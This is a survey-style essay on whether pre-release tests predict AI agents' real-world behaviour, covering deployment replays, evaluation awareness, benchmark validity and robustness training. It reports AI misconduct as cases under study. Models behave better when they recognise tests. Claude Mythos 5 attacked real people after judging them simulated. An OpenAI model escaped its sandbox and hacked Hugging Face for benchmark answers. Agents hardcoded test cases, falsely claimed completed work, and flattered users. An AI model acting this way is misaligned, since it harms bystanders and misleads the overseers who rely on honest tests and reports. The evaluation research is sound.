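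Outsiders also can't see a commercial model's full reasoning, which the graders use to judge deception. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1, though the difference was not statistically significant. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to five models. Hiding the reasoning raised the error most for concealed uncertainty, roughly tripling it. A grader that sees only a confident answer can't tell whether the model had doubts.

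The WildChat replays also produced calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate seen in production, which shows that old conversations can expose a new model's peculiar faults.

Forecasts from WildChat were much less accurate for the six failures that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, such as lying about tools and falsely promising to work in the background. They report errors about 37 times as large as for the other failures, which is hard to reconcile with their finding that 95% of forecasts were within a factor of 11. An error factor is never below 1, so errors 37 times as large would mean forecasts off by a factor of at least 37. Forecasts for these six were also significantly worse on a statistical score that allows for sampling noise, but that score penalises errors on common failures more heavily, and the four most common failures in GPT-5.4's traffic were all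 among these six. WildChat is probably a poorer guide to agents, since it contains few long tasks with tools, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare developers. They collected replies from 15 models, made by four companies, to 10,000 prompts and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, the tool that has one model invent risky scenarios for another. The two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

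This agreement is surprising because Petri looks for serious misconduct, while about two thirds of the WildChat conversations had at most two user messages and 3% were only a greeting. Perhaps everyday behaviour reflects a general tendency that also governs high-stakes situations. Or perhaps Petri's overall score mostly reflects everyday weaknesses, such as made-up facts and poorly judged refusals, in which case we could learn little from the agreement about rare, serious misconduct. Sheahan and Carroll don't know which explanation is right. The agreement might also come partly from release dates, if newer models do better on both measures. They used release dates to identify some unlabelled models in the Petri chart. The judge, an OpenAI model, may also favour other OpenAI models. Repeating the exercise with o3 as the judge barely changed the order, but o3 is an OpenAI model too.

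### Can models tell a replay from a test?

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is in a test. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test will look safer than it is. Replays should give fewer clues than invented scenarios, since everything before the new reply comes from real use. Williams and colleagues checked this for GPT-5.2 with three measures:

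| Measure | Real conversations | Replays | Conventional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| A separate GPT-5.2 detector reads the conversation and classifies it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning states that it is in an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% in scheming tests, 1.2% in reward-hacking tests, 0% in capability tests |
| The reasoning considers how overseers or graders work ("metagaming") | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.8–76% |

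The detector relied mostly on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called "solution.py". Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests involved homework or users trying out the model.

The measures can give very different results for the same test. The detector flagged nearly every run in all 15 tests in the scheming group, but in eight of them GPT-5.2's reasoning never stated that it was in a test. Most of the group's 26.8% average comes from one large test, where the rate was 43.7%. A detector that is asked directly can therefore recognise a test that the working model never mentions.

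In these measurements, GPT-5.2 replayed its own conversations. In a forecast, a new model continues a conversation that an older one began, and the change in style might reveal the test. The GPT-5.4 forecasts suggest that this isn't a serious problem. When GPT-5.4 continued GPT-5.2's conversations, it mentioned being in a test 2.7 times per 100,000 replies, compared with 2.2 in real use.

A commenter on a forum post about *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* says that models, in both real use and replays, sometimes suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file has changed unexpectedly. The commenter suggests that this is why models show slightly less suspicion in replays without simulated tools than in production. Even realistic faults in a fault-injection test may therefore alert a model that it is being tested.

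Newer models more often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published in December 2026 by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. This figure isn't comparable to the 5% for replays, because these runs really were tests. The closest figure for GPT-5.2 is the 26.8% in scheming tests, though the tests and the criteria differ.

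Measures that depend on written reasoning may also become less reliable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's article, conclude that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, says that GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models. A model that can do this could also suspect a test without writing it down. The same problem affects deployment simulation, whose graders read the reasoning to detect deception.

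### When recognition changes behaviour

Recognising a test distorts the result only if the model then behaves differently. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the runs it thinks are tests and in 5% of all others. If it recognises 96% of tests, its failure rate in tests will be about 1.2%. If it mistakes 5% of real conversations for tests, its failure rate in production will be 4.8%. A model that misbehaved equally often whether or not it thought it was being tested would have the same failure rate in both, however many tests it recognised. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this property evaluation invariance.

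Some experiments have found that models misbehave more when they are less aware of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes one from Anthropic's report on Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features linked to recognising fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less often and misbehaved more. Part of the increase may have another cause, since a model that is worse at noticing suspicious content might also be less wary of harmful requests.

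OpenAI found a gap in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable production situations, and the gaps were largest for the models that most often misidentified what the test was about. In an experiment, telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it the test's true purpose or a false one changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions.

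A small experiment on a newer model at first seems to contradict this. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude models in a test that tempts them to cheat, then added one sentence saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. The sentence cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. But the sentence also hints at the test's purpose, so the result may be another example of what Hsu and Arnesen describe. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days and calls it very tentative.

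Counting how often a model recognises tests therefore doesn't reveal the size or direction of the error. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, a judge model concluded from readings of Mythos 5.2's internal activity that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice in 43% of transcripts. cheema points out that Anthropic didn't report whether those choices were better or worse than the ones the model would otherwise have made. Finding out would require running the same scenarios with the awareness strengthened or suppressed and comparing the failure rates.

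Misbehaviour in a test still counts as evidence when the model believes that nothing in the test is real. During an AISI security test in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to carry out a supply-chain attack (one that reaches victims through software they rely on) against real people who had nothing to do with the test. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded, with invalid justifications, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people.

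## How well test scores predict performance in use

Predictive validity is how well a test result forecasts performance in production. A test score can support three claims: that one agent is better than another, that a new version is better or worse than the old one, or that an agent will fail at a certain rate. The same test can be reliable for one of these claims but not for another. Suppose three agents score 90%, 80% and 70% in a test and then succeed at 75%, 65% and 55% of real tasks. The test ranking was correct, but every score was 15 points too high. If they had scored 71%, 70% and 69% and then succeeded at 69%, 70% and 71% of real tasks, every score would have been within 2 points of the real success rate, but the ranking would have been backwards.

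### The data each claim needs

| Claim | Paired data | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A is better than agent B | Test scores and production success rates for several agents that handle similar requests | How often the test puts two agents in the right order |
| The new version is better or worse | The change in test score and the change in production, for many releases | How often the test gets the direction right |
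| The agent will fail 5% of the time | Test and production failure rates for the same agent, with the same definition of failure | How far apart the two rates are |

A few pairs of test scores and real-world results are weak evidence that a test predicts performance in use. A random ordering of three agents is right one time in six, while a random ordering of five is right one time in 120. A test with no predictive value would still correctly indicate whether performance improved or worsened for at least eight of ten releases about 5% of the time. If nine of ten releases are improvements, someone who always predicts an improvement will be right nine times without running any test.

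Developers seldom publish a task-success score beside a production failure rate. One reason is that real conversations have no answer key, so people have to judge a sample of them. Measuring a 5% failure rate to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 conversations. Companies also tend to release only agents that did well in tests, so nobody learns how the low scorers would have done in production. OpenAI's deployment simulation is a partial exception because it published forecasts beside production rates. But those rates cover misbehaviour in single replies, not completed tasks, and overall the forecasts were no more accurate than assuming the rates would stay the same.

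### How companies evaluate the agents they deploy

Many companies don't use benchmarks. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on interviews with 20 teams in 2025 and a survey of practitioners, 86 of whom worked on agents in production or pilot use. Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark and relied on A/B tests, user feedback and monitoring. An A/B test gives randomly chosen users the new version and the rest the old one, then compares the results.

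The other five teams built their own benchmarks. One wrote its tasks from scratch with answers from experts, and four adapted material they already had, such as logs and support tickets. Of the 31 people who answered the survey's question about evaluation methods, 74% said people checked outputs and 52% said a language model judged them. Respondents could choose more than one method.

The teams gave practical reasons for not having a benchmark. Regulated industries have little public data, and some teams needed months to collect and label their own. Other teams customise the agent for each client, so a benchmark for one client doesn't suit the next. Some mistakes also take a long time to notice. For example, an error in insurance paperwork prepared by an agent may only be discovered when an approval is late or someone loses money. Coding agents are easier to evaluate because a program can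 compile and test what they write.

A/B testing measures the agent with real users, real tools and the current mix of requests, so unlike a benchmark, it doesn't rely on the assumption that a test resembles production. It shows directly whether a new version is better, at least on the outcome the company measures. Upgrades need this check because a generally more capable model can make a particular agent worse. Pan and colleagues describe teams that keep old models running beside new ones because an upgrade can break an agent built around the old model's behaviour.

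Measuring failures in live use exposes users to them, and even one deleted database is too many. Suppose a new version raises the rate of serious failures from 0.2% to 0.3%. A company would need about 39,000 conversations with each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise. By then the new version would have caused about 117 serious failures, 39 more than the old one. At 1,000 conversations a day in total, the test would take 78 days.

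The teams in the study reduce this risk by restricting their agents. In the survey, 68% of deployed agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about half served mainly the company's own employees. An A/B test is much riskier for an agent that acts alone on customers' accounts.

None of this shows that working without a benchmark is safe. Pan and colleagues recruited participants partly through their professional networks and included only agents that had reached production or a pilot, so they would have missed any teams that skipped benchmarks and whose agents failed early. They also advise against reading their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

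### Tests compared with other tests

Some of the largest published gaps are between scores on two tests, with no real use involved. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents by having them build other agents, such as one that translates scientific PDFs. The coding agent receives a written requirement and two example cases, and gets feedback on how its work does on those cases. The researchers then freeze the agent it built and run it on six cases that the coding agent has never seen.

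Of 50 attempts to build an agent from scratch, 11 produced an agent that scored at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases. Those 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the unseen cases. In one of them, the coding agent had written the two example cases directly into the program.

This gap is wider than a random choice of cases would produce, because the researchers designed the unseen cases to cover parts of the requirement that the examples leave out. Five other tasks give a fairer comparison because their visible and unseen cases came from the same pool. In these tasks, the coding agent had to improve an existing agent's score on a known benchmark. The improved agents gained 13.1 points on the visible cases but only 1.8 on the unseen ones.

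Chance explains some of that difference, since the researchers kept whichever version scored highest on the visible cases, which favors lucky versions. But on the PinchBench benchmark, the coding agent DeepSeek-V4-Pro raised the visible score by 59.4 points while the unseen score fell by 15.1. Its agent looked for keywords in each task and then followed instructions written for the kinds of task in the visible cases.

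The examples did help, however. In a smaller experiment, using two examples instead of none raised scores on unseen cases by about 34 points for PDF translation and 29 for making presentations. Two more examples brought no further gain. A developer can therefore use example cases to build an agent but needs separate ones to predict how well it will do. Developers also need to check the coding agent's claims of success, because in 9 of 61 final reports it said it had completed work when its own records showed otherwise.

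Scoring rules can have a similar effect. In *Moving Generality from Model to Modeler*, Chen, Zeng and Barros (2026) had an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, rebuild published methods for predicting when machines will fail, then ran them on machines left out of the training data. One task was to predict how many operating cycles a simulated jet engine had left. The published papers treat any engine with more than 125 cycles left as having exactly 125. Under that rule, three of the four rebuilt methods came close to their published errors, with typical errors of 13.7 to 18.7 cycles. When the four methods had to predict the true remaining life of the same engines, their errors rose to between 31 and 37 cycles.

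The rule matters even for engines closer to failure than one with 200 cycles left, which needs no urgent repair. On engines within 125 cycles of failure, the methods that had to predict the true figure were off by 25 to 34 cycles. A maintenance manager who relied on the published errors would expect far more accurate warnings.

In the study's most dramatic but least certain result, methods with published accuracies of 99.7–99.9% at diagnosing faulty bearings reached only 58–67% on bearings they had not seen. Chen and colleagues couldn't obtain the original division of the data, and the agent never reproduced the published figures, so the rebuilt methods may be worse than the originals, although a separate model judged them faithful.

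### Passing tests and passing review

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared an automated test with expert judgement in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026). The test, SWE-bench Verified, grades an agent's change to a piece of software by running the project's tests. In real projects, a maintainer also has to review the change and decide whether to merge it into the project. For the study, four maintainers from three projects reviewed changes by five models without knowing who or what had written them.

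On average, the agents' changes passed the automated tests for about 56% of the 95 issues. The share that the maintainers would have merged was about 35 percentage points lower. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted in the past, and approved only 68% of them. To account for this inconsistency, METR divided the agents' merge rates by 0.68, which reduced the gap to about 24 points. This adjustment assumes that the maintainers' strictness affects human and machine work in the same proportion.

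Maintainers rejected some changes for their style and others because they didn't fix the problem or broke other code. Automated tests can therefore miss functional errors as well as style problems.

These decisions were hypothetical, so the study doesn't fully measure real use. The maintainers lacked their usual automated checks, and the agents couldn't revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer normally would. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025. METR claims only that the test score overstates how much of the agents' first attempt a project would accept, not that agents can't write acceptable code.

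The study is less informative about which agent is better. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Opus 4 on 60, but GPT-5's code quality was substantially worse than that of the Anthropic models, so its one-issue lead could easily disappear on review. As newer versions came out, test scores rose about 10 points a year faster than adjusted merge rates. That difference shrank to 4 points, with a standard error of 12, when METR counted only models that were the best available at their release.

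### A simulated shop and a real one

The best-known comparison with real use involves vending machines. *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) has agents run a simulated vending business. Each agent starts with $500, orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee of $2. A formula calculates sales from the price, day of the week, weather and choice of products. Over five runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of $2,218 in cash and stock, while a person who tried the task once ended with $844. The model's results varied widely, and its worst run ended with $476.

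In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025 and lost money. It sold metal cubes for less than it had paid and let customers talk it into discounts. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

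Many of these failures couldn't have happened in the simulation, because it used a formula to calculate sales and had no customers who could ask for discounts. Petersson, whose company Andon Labs built both the simulation and the shop, argues in PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping Test* that simulated tests don't capture how agents behave under real economic and social pressure.

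Still, this comparison is uncontrolled because the published simulation results don't include Claude Sonnet 3.7, the shop's agent had different tools, and its customers worked for an AI company and enjoyed trying to trick it. One shop also can't show how much results vary. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) offers somewhat broader evidence from seven real machines, six models and more than 500 users. None of the agents made a meaningful profit, even though staff regularly stepped in. One agent sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000 and then let him pay the $1,000 with the credit.

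This evidence suggests that good simulated results overstated how profitable an agent would be with customers like these. It doesn't show whether the simulation ranks models correctly. Testing that would require running the same models in both settings under similar conditions.

The real shops did better in a second phase, described in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), when newer models had better tools and instructions to check prices and delivery times before making an offer. Weeks with losses largely disappeared. Because the models, tools and instructions all changed, the result doesn't show how much each contributed. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by June 2026, Petersson doubted that people could do much better at running a vending machine.

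Success with vending machines did not predict how an Andon Labs agent would handle many parallel requests. About 25 journalists at Fortune asked the agent to buy supplies for a conference. It received dozens of requests at once, lost track of several orders, and recorded purchases it hadn't made. It then ordered everything the night before the event, and the supplies arrived just in time.

Developers can use such experience to improve the tests. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a revised simulation based on lessons from the real vending machines. It lasts a year and adds complications such as adversarial suppliers. These changes should make it better at predicting problems like those Andon Labs has already met.

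### Two releases where the tests missed the problem

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT much more sycophantic. The model flattered users and encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. It later said that its pre-release tests had generally looked good and that users in its A/B test had seemed to like the new version. A few expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

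The A/B test measured whether users liked the model, and people often like flattery. Unrealistic inputs weren't the main problem, because the test used real people and real conversations. An A/B test can predict the measured outcome correctly and still lead to a bad release if the company measures the wrong outcome.

In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs intermittently made Claude's answers worse. One bug sent some requests to servers set up for very long inputs. It affected 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour, according to Anthropic's post-mortem. Anthropic's evaluations didn't show the decline that users reported, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes.

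A test before the model's release couldn't have found these bugs, because they appeared afterwards. Repeating the test on the live service might also have missed them. Suppose a benchmark has 500 tasks, 0.8% of them reach the wrong server, and half of those fail as a result. The score drops by 0.4 points. Bjarnason and colleagues found that scores from identical evaluations can differ by several points, so nobody would notice the drop. In a service with a million conversations a day, the same bug would cause 4,000 of them to fail.

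### Different inputs and incomplete requirements

A coding agent once made a key-value store, a simple database that saves values and returns them on request, about six times faster. The new version passed every test, but it no longer stored the data. The benchmark generated its values from a predictable pattern, so the program recalculated each value when it was needed. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recounts this story, which Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, told at a conference.

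*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the example to separate two causes of misleading test results. The first, the requirement gap, arises when written requirements leave out something that people want. Nobody had written that the database must keep whatever values its users supply, because it seemed too obvious to mention. The second, the model gap, is the difference between test conditions and real conditions, where "model" means a model of the environment, not a language model. Here, the difference was that real users store values that no program can recalculate.

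The tests and the written requirements need separate fixes. Unpredictable test values would expose this particular trick but leave the requirements incomplete. Adding a requirement to store users' data would make the trick a clear violation, but tests with predictable values would still miss it.

OpenAI's lack of a test for sycophancy was a requirement gap, since the company wanted an honest assistant but hadn't made honesty a condition for release. The vending simulation had a model gap, since its customers couldn't bargain. In an older engineering example from Lorica, trained nurses alone can't adequately test a medical device that patients will use themselves.

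Adding more AI reviewers doesn't necessarily help, because reviewers who work from the same incomplete requirements as the agent that wrote the program can miss the same omission. Krentsel and colleagues argue that finding the omission requires outside information, either from the people who want the software or from its actual use.

### Grading that agents can exploit

A test score can also mislead because an agent finds an easier way to earn it. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, audited 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. They used a language model to look for three things in each record: a shortcut that the benchmark left open, evidence that the agent used it, and credit from the grader as a result. Where possible, they measured the inflation as

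G = score with the shortcut − score without it

In one task, the agent had to design a sorting network, a fixed series of comparisons that puts numbers in order. The best design was already public, and the agent submitted it and received full marks. The auditors found no sign that the agent had searched for a solution independently.

The auditors found evidence of shortcuts in 67.0% of the records from one benchmark, Frontier Science, and in 66.7% of the tasks in another, AutoLab. Where they could compare scores with and without the shortcut, the difference, G, ranged from 0.45 to 1.00, where 1.00 is the difference between no credit and full credit. The two percentages cover only two of the 15 benchmarks, and G can be calculated only where the auditors have a suitable score without the shortcut, so these figures don't show that the average benchmark score is inflated by half.

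Some shortcuts that agents take in tests are also useful in practice. An engineer who needs a sorting network would be glad to receive the best published one. The score is misleading only as evidence that the agent can design something new. If most real requests have published answers, the score might predict success quite well. Looking up answers online, as agents did for GAIA, is a less useful shortcut because a customer's question will rarely have an answer key on the internet.

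In July 2026, an OpenAI model caused real damage while looking for a shortcut on a cybersecurity benchmark. It exploited a previously unknown flaw in its test environment and reached the internet. Krentsel and colleagues recount that it then broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for the benchmark's solutions.

Graders can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that tests from open-source projects can be too strict, because programmers wrote them to check one change, not to accept every valid solution. Wrongly rejected and wrongly accepted work can cancel out, so an overall score may look accurate even when many individual grades are wrong.

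### Changes after release

A test measures how an agent performs under the test's conditions, but those conditions change. Krentsel and colleagues give the example of a program that runs correctly until a driver update leaves it with too little memory. Users' behavior also changes, and they may bring an agent complicated refund requests once it handles simple ones well.

Krentsel and colleagues recommend releasing software in stages to limit the harm from problems that tests miss:

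1. Replay past requests or simulate new ones.
2. Run the new version on copies of live requests without letting it affect users.
3. Release it to a small group.
4. Expand gradually, with automatic checks and a tested way to go back.

A company that runs an agent on copies of live requests has to block or simulate any action with real effects, such as issuing a refund. Otherwise, the customer will receive two refunds.

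Staged release can also supply the paired data that developers now lack. Before each release, a company would record the test scores of the old and new versions and its forecast of the new version's failure rate. During the small release, it would have people judge random samples of conversations with both versions from the same week, using the same definition of failure. The company could then compare the change predicted by the test scores with the actual change, and the forecast failure rate with the actual rate. It would need to keep the results of releases that it withdrew, because those are the cases where its tests were most likely to have been wrong.

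## Training and designing agents to withstand perturbations

Finding a failure in a test helps users only if a developer then fixes it and the fix also works outside the test. A developer can give the agent better instructions, train the model differently, or add safeguards, which are software that limits what the agent can do regardless of the model's output. Researchers have tested all three on benchmarks, but none of the studies below compared failure rates in production before and after the change.

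### Warning the agent

Besides ToolMaze's standard prompt, Zhu and colleagues wrote a failure-aware one. It warns that tools "may occasionally fail or return unexpected data" and tells the agent to check whether each result makes sense. It adds that other tools may do the same job, and that the agent should stop and report the problem if nothing works. These are some of the success rates (in per cent) with the standard prompt and then with the warning:

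| Model | No fault | Explicit, transient | Silent, transient | Silent, permanent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 71.25 → 68.75 | 59.75 → 65.25 | 6.75 → 43.25 | 9.00 → 34.00 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.00 → 76.25 | 49.00 → 75.50 | 5.75 → 27.75 | 6.00 → 25.25 |
| GLM-5.1 | 75.75 → 74.75 | 60.00 → 66.25 | 8.00 → 14.75 | 8.50 → 17.00 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 42.00 → 44.50 | 42.25 → 48.75 | 3.25 → 9.50 | 2.25 → 6.00 |
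| MiniMax-M2.7 | 56.50 → 55.50 | 36.50 → 44.25 | 9.50 → 9.25 | 7.25 → 9.00 |

With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did almost as well with brief explicit errors as with none. It could already repeat a failed call but often didn't without the warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro could likewise recognise many absurd values once warned, but it stayed about 25 points below its score without faults, so the missing warning explains only part of its losses. The warning barely changed MiniMax-M2.7's results on silent faults, either because the model can't spot the bad values or because it doesn't act on the warning.

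The prompt also changes several things at once. With permanent faults, some of the gain may come from permitting the agent to stop. The argument that agents lack suspicion is strongest for silent transient faults, where the agent only has to notice the problem and call the tool again.

It is unclear whether the warning lowers scores on ordinary tasks. Gemini lost 2.5 points, but the average loss across all nine models was about half a point, which could easily be chance. Zhu and colleagues also describe using the warning only on tasks with faults, so the second clean score may be a rerun with the standard prompt.

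A different instruction, to report unavailable data and never make up a value, did little against bad data that looks normal. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, 2026) tested four agents on tasks with real files and databases. With the instruction, confident wrong answers fell from 17.3% of runs to 13.7%, but they stayed at about 40% when a tool returned only part of the data. In one such run without the instruction, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 when the full table came to $48,750. The agent had correctly added the rows it received, without making anything up.

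### Guidance and training compared

Bench2Robust allows a direct comparison between instructions and training. Chen and colleagues gave the small model Qwen3-4B written guidance on which tools can replace each other, when to retry or stop, and how often earlier runs had recovered from each error. Separately, they trained the model by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and training makes the better attempts more likely. With frequent tool failures, the success rates on 402 retail tasks that the researchers had kept out of training were:

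| | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.1% | 36.9% |
| Trained model | 26.4% | 40.8% |

Guidance helped more than training, and using both helped most. Without injected failures, all four versions scored about 64–65%, so even using both recovered less than half of the points lost to the failures.

Guidance helped more than training with timeouts, adding 20.0 points to the success rate, while training added another 5.6. With factual errors in tool results, guidance lowered success by 4.6 points and training raised it by 10.5. The guidance also used recovery statistics that were updated after every task with the benchmark's pass-or-fail result. This advantage may be hard to reproduce in production, where a company may not learn for weeks whether a task succeeded.

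### NoisyAgent

*Learning to Act under Noise* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a training method called NoisyAgent. The model makes many attempts at each task. At first, every attempt has a simulated user who communicates clearly and tools that work. Later, up to half of the attempts contain noise. In the noisy ones, the user may be ambiguous, contradictory or long-winded, and the tools may fail or return truncated, misleading or padded results.

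Training compares each attempt only with attempts at the same task under the same condition, clean or noisy:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. Suppose 80% of clean attempts and 40% of noisy ones succeed. When each half is compared with its own average, a clean success has an advantage of 0.5 and a noisy success 1.2, so the model learns more from succeeding under harder conditions. If the two halves shared one average, both successes would have an advantage of about 0.8. When the noisy success rate comes within 5 percentage points of the clean one, the training program adds more noise and makes the noise harder to handle.

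The fairest comparison is with GSPO, the algorithm that NoisyAgent builds on, trained without noise. These are averages over six kinds of task from τ²-bench and VitaBench:

| Model and training | Clean score | Noisy score | Relative degradation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, original | 19.3 | 14.9 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, GSPO | 28.6 | 22.1 | 23% |
| Qwen3-8B, NoisyAgent | 29.9 | 25.9 | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B, original | 28.7 | 21.5 | 25% |
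| Qwen3-32B, GSPO | 35.9 | 27.5 | 24% |
| Qwen3-32B, NoisyAgent | 37.7 | 32.1 | 15% |

Ordinary training raised both scores but left the relative loss almost unchanged, while training with noise cut it by more than a third. NoisyAgent also beat GRPO and DAPO, two other training algorithms used without noise, on all six kinds of task. Its gains on clean tasks are only one or two points, and a second training run might not reproduce them. The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar pattern for a large released model, which scored about the same or slightly higher on clean tasks and much higher on noisy ones.

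NoisyAgent training worked much better when it mixed clean and noisy attempts. On food-delivery tasks with noise, Qwen3-8B scored 11.75 before training, 21.5 after training on the mix, and 13.25 after training only on noisy attempts. *Can Agents Generalize to the Open World?* (2026), which used a different training method, found that disturbing 30% of the examples worked better than disturbing 20%, while 40% brought little or no further gain.

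### Learning the tester's faults

An agent trained on simulated faults may learn to handle those particular faults and little else. For instance, if every simulated timeout contains the same sentence, the model can learn to retry when it reads that sentence.

NoisyAgent's results don't rule this out. The noisy scores come from AgentNoiseBench, Wang and colleagues' benchmark. Its categories of noise are nearly the same as those used in training, and several researchers worked on both projects. According to an appendix, the training tasks also come from τ²-bench and VitaBench, the benchmarks AgentNoiseBench builds on. The GSPO model was trained on the same tasks without the noise, so some of NoisyAgent's advantage may come from training on the kinds of noise in the test.

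A tester can check for this by holding out whole types of fault. The agent might train on timeouts and truncated results, then face expired passwords and outdated prices in the test. Holding out tasks isn't enough, because a new task can contain a familiar fault. Neither Bench2Robust nor NoisyAgent held out fault types, though Bench2Robust did hold out tasks.

In *AgentRobustBench*, Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model on typos, duplicate tools and misleading tool descriptions, but held out runtime errors such as timeouts. In the test, runtime errors lowered this model's score by 23.1 points, compared with 31.5 for a version trained only on clean examples. The researchers describe this as closing about 27% of the gap.

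However, the original model lost only 23.7 points without either kind of training. Its accuracy with runtime errors was about 37%. Clean training lowered this to 32%, while training with perturbations raised it to 41%. Most of the apparent transfer therefore came from avoiding the loss that clean training caused. The test also rewarded persistence, because only the first call failed and a correct retry always earned full credit. An agent that has only learned to keep trying would do badly when a tool is permanently unavailable.

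A second experiment in the same study measures how much a test can overstate the benefit of training on perturbations when it uses faults the model has trained on. On tasks with misleading information about tools, the model trained on clean examples got 18.8% right. Training on other kinds of perturbation raised this by 4.2 points, to 23.0%. Including the misleading information in training brought the total gain to 11.5 points, for a score of 30.3%.

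*PALADIN* (2025), which trains agents on examples of successful recovery, also reports that its agents can recover from failures they weren't trained on. *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) depends less on a tester's list of faults because it turns the agent's own execution errors into training examples. But those errors come from the training environment, which may not contain the faults that matter in production.

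### Safeguards for a refund agent

Suppose a customer asks a shop's agent to refund a $60 jacket. The agent looks up the order, checks the refund policy and calls the payment tool.

If the order lookup times out, the surrounding software can let the agent retry it twice. If each retry has a 50% chance of working, two retries resolve 75% of these faults. A refused login needs a different rule, because retrying it won't help. If the payment tool times out, the software should check for an existing refund before it allows a second call.

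*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) found that after a fault, agents went back to the same tool at least three times in a row in up to 22.2% of trials. A retry limit would save time and money in such cases, but it probably wouldn't prevent many wrong answers. In Kaynar and colleagues' persistent-fault tests, agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times gave a confident wrong answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for agents that repeated it once or not at all. None of these studies measured the effect of a retry limit on its own.

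A second source of data protects against wrong values. If the order tool returns $600 for the jacket, the software can compare this with the card company's record of the original payment and block the refund if the two differ. The closest safeguard with measured results is a monitor that Kaynar and colleagues built. It uses ordinary code to check whether the figures in an agent's answer appear in the tool results, recalculates totals, and sends suspect answers back for revision. It also brings in a stronger language model after errors. The monitor raised the share of correct answers from 45.6% to 56.3% and cut the share of confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%.

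The monitor helped much less when tools returned partial data. Wrong answers fell only from 38.3% to 32.1%, because a total computed from half the rows still agrees with those rows. The $600 refund would pass the same check because it matches what the order tool returned. Only an independent record can reveal the error, and the study didn't test one. Asking a language model to judge the answers was no substitute. In an early version of the monitor that did this, 39 of 118 vetoes rejected correct answers and 46 rejected wrong ones.

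The software can require confirmation before an irreversible action. For example, it can show the customer the amount and the card, and release the payment only after the customer agrees. Instructing the agent to ask is less reliable. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 models that were told to ask a question instead of guessing when an office request was ambiguous. The models still changed something without asking in 38.8% of runs on such tasks. Customer confirmation can't catch every error, because a customer who is owed $60 may confirm a payment of $600. An employee should confirm large amounts.

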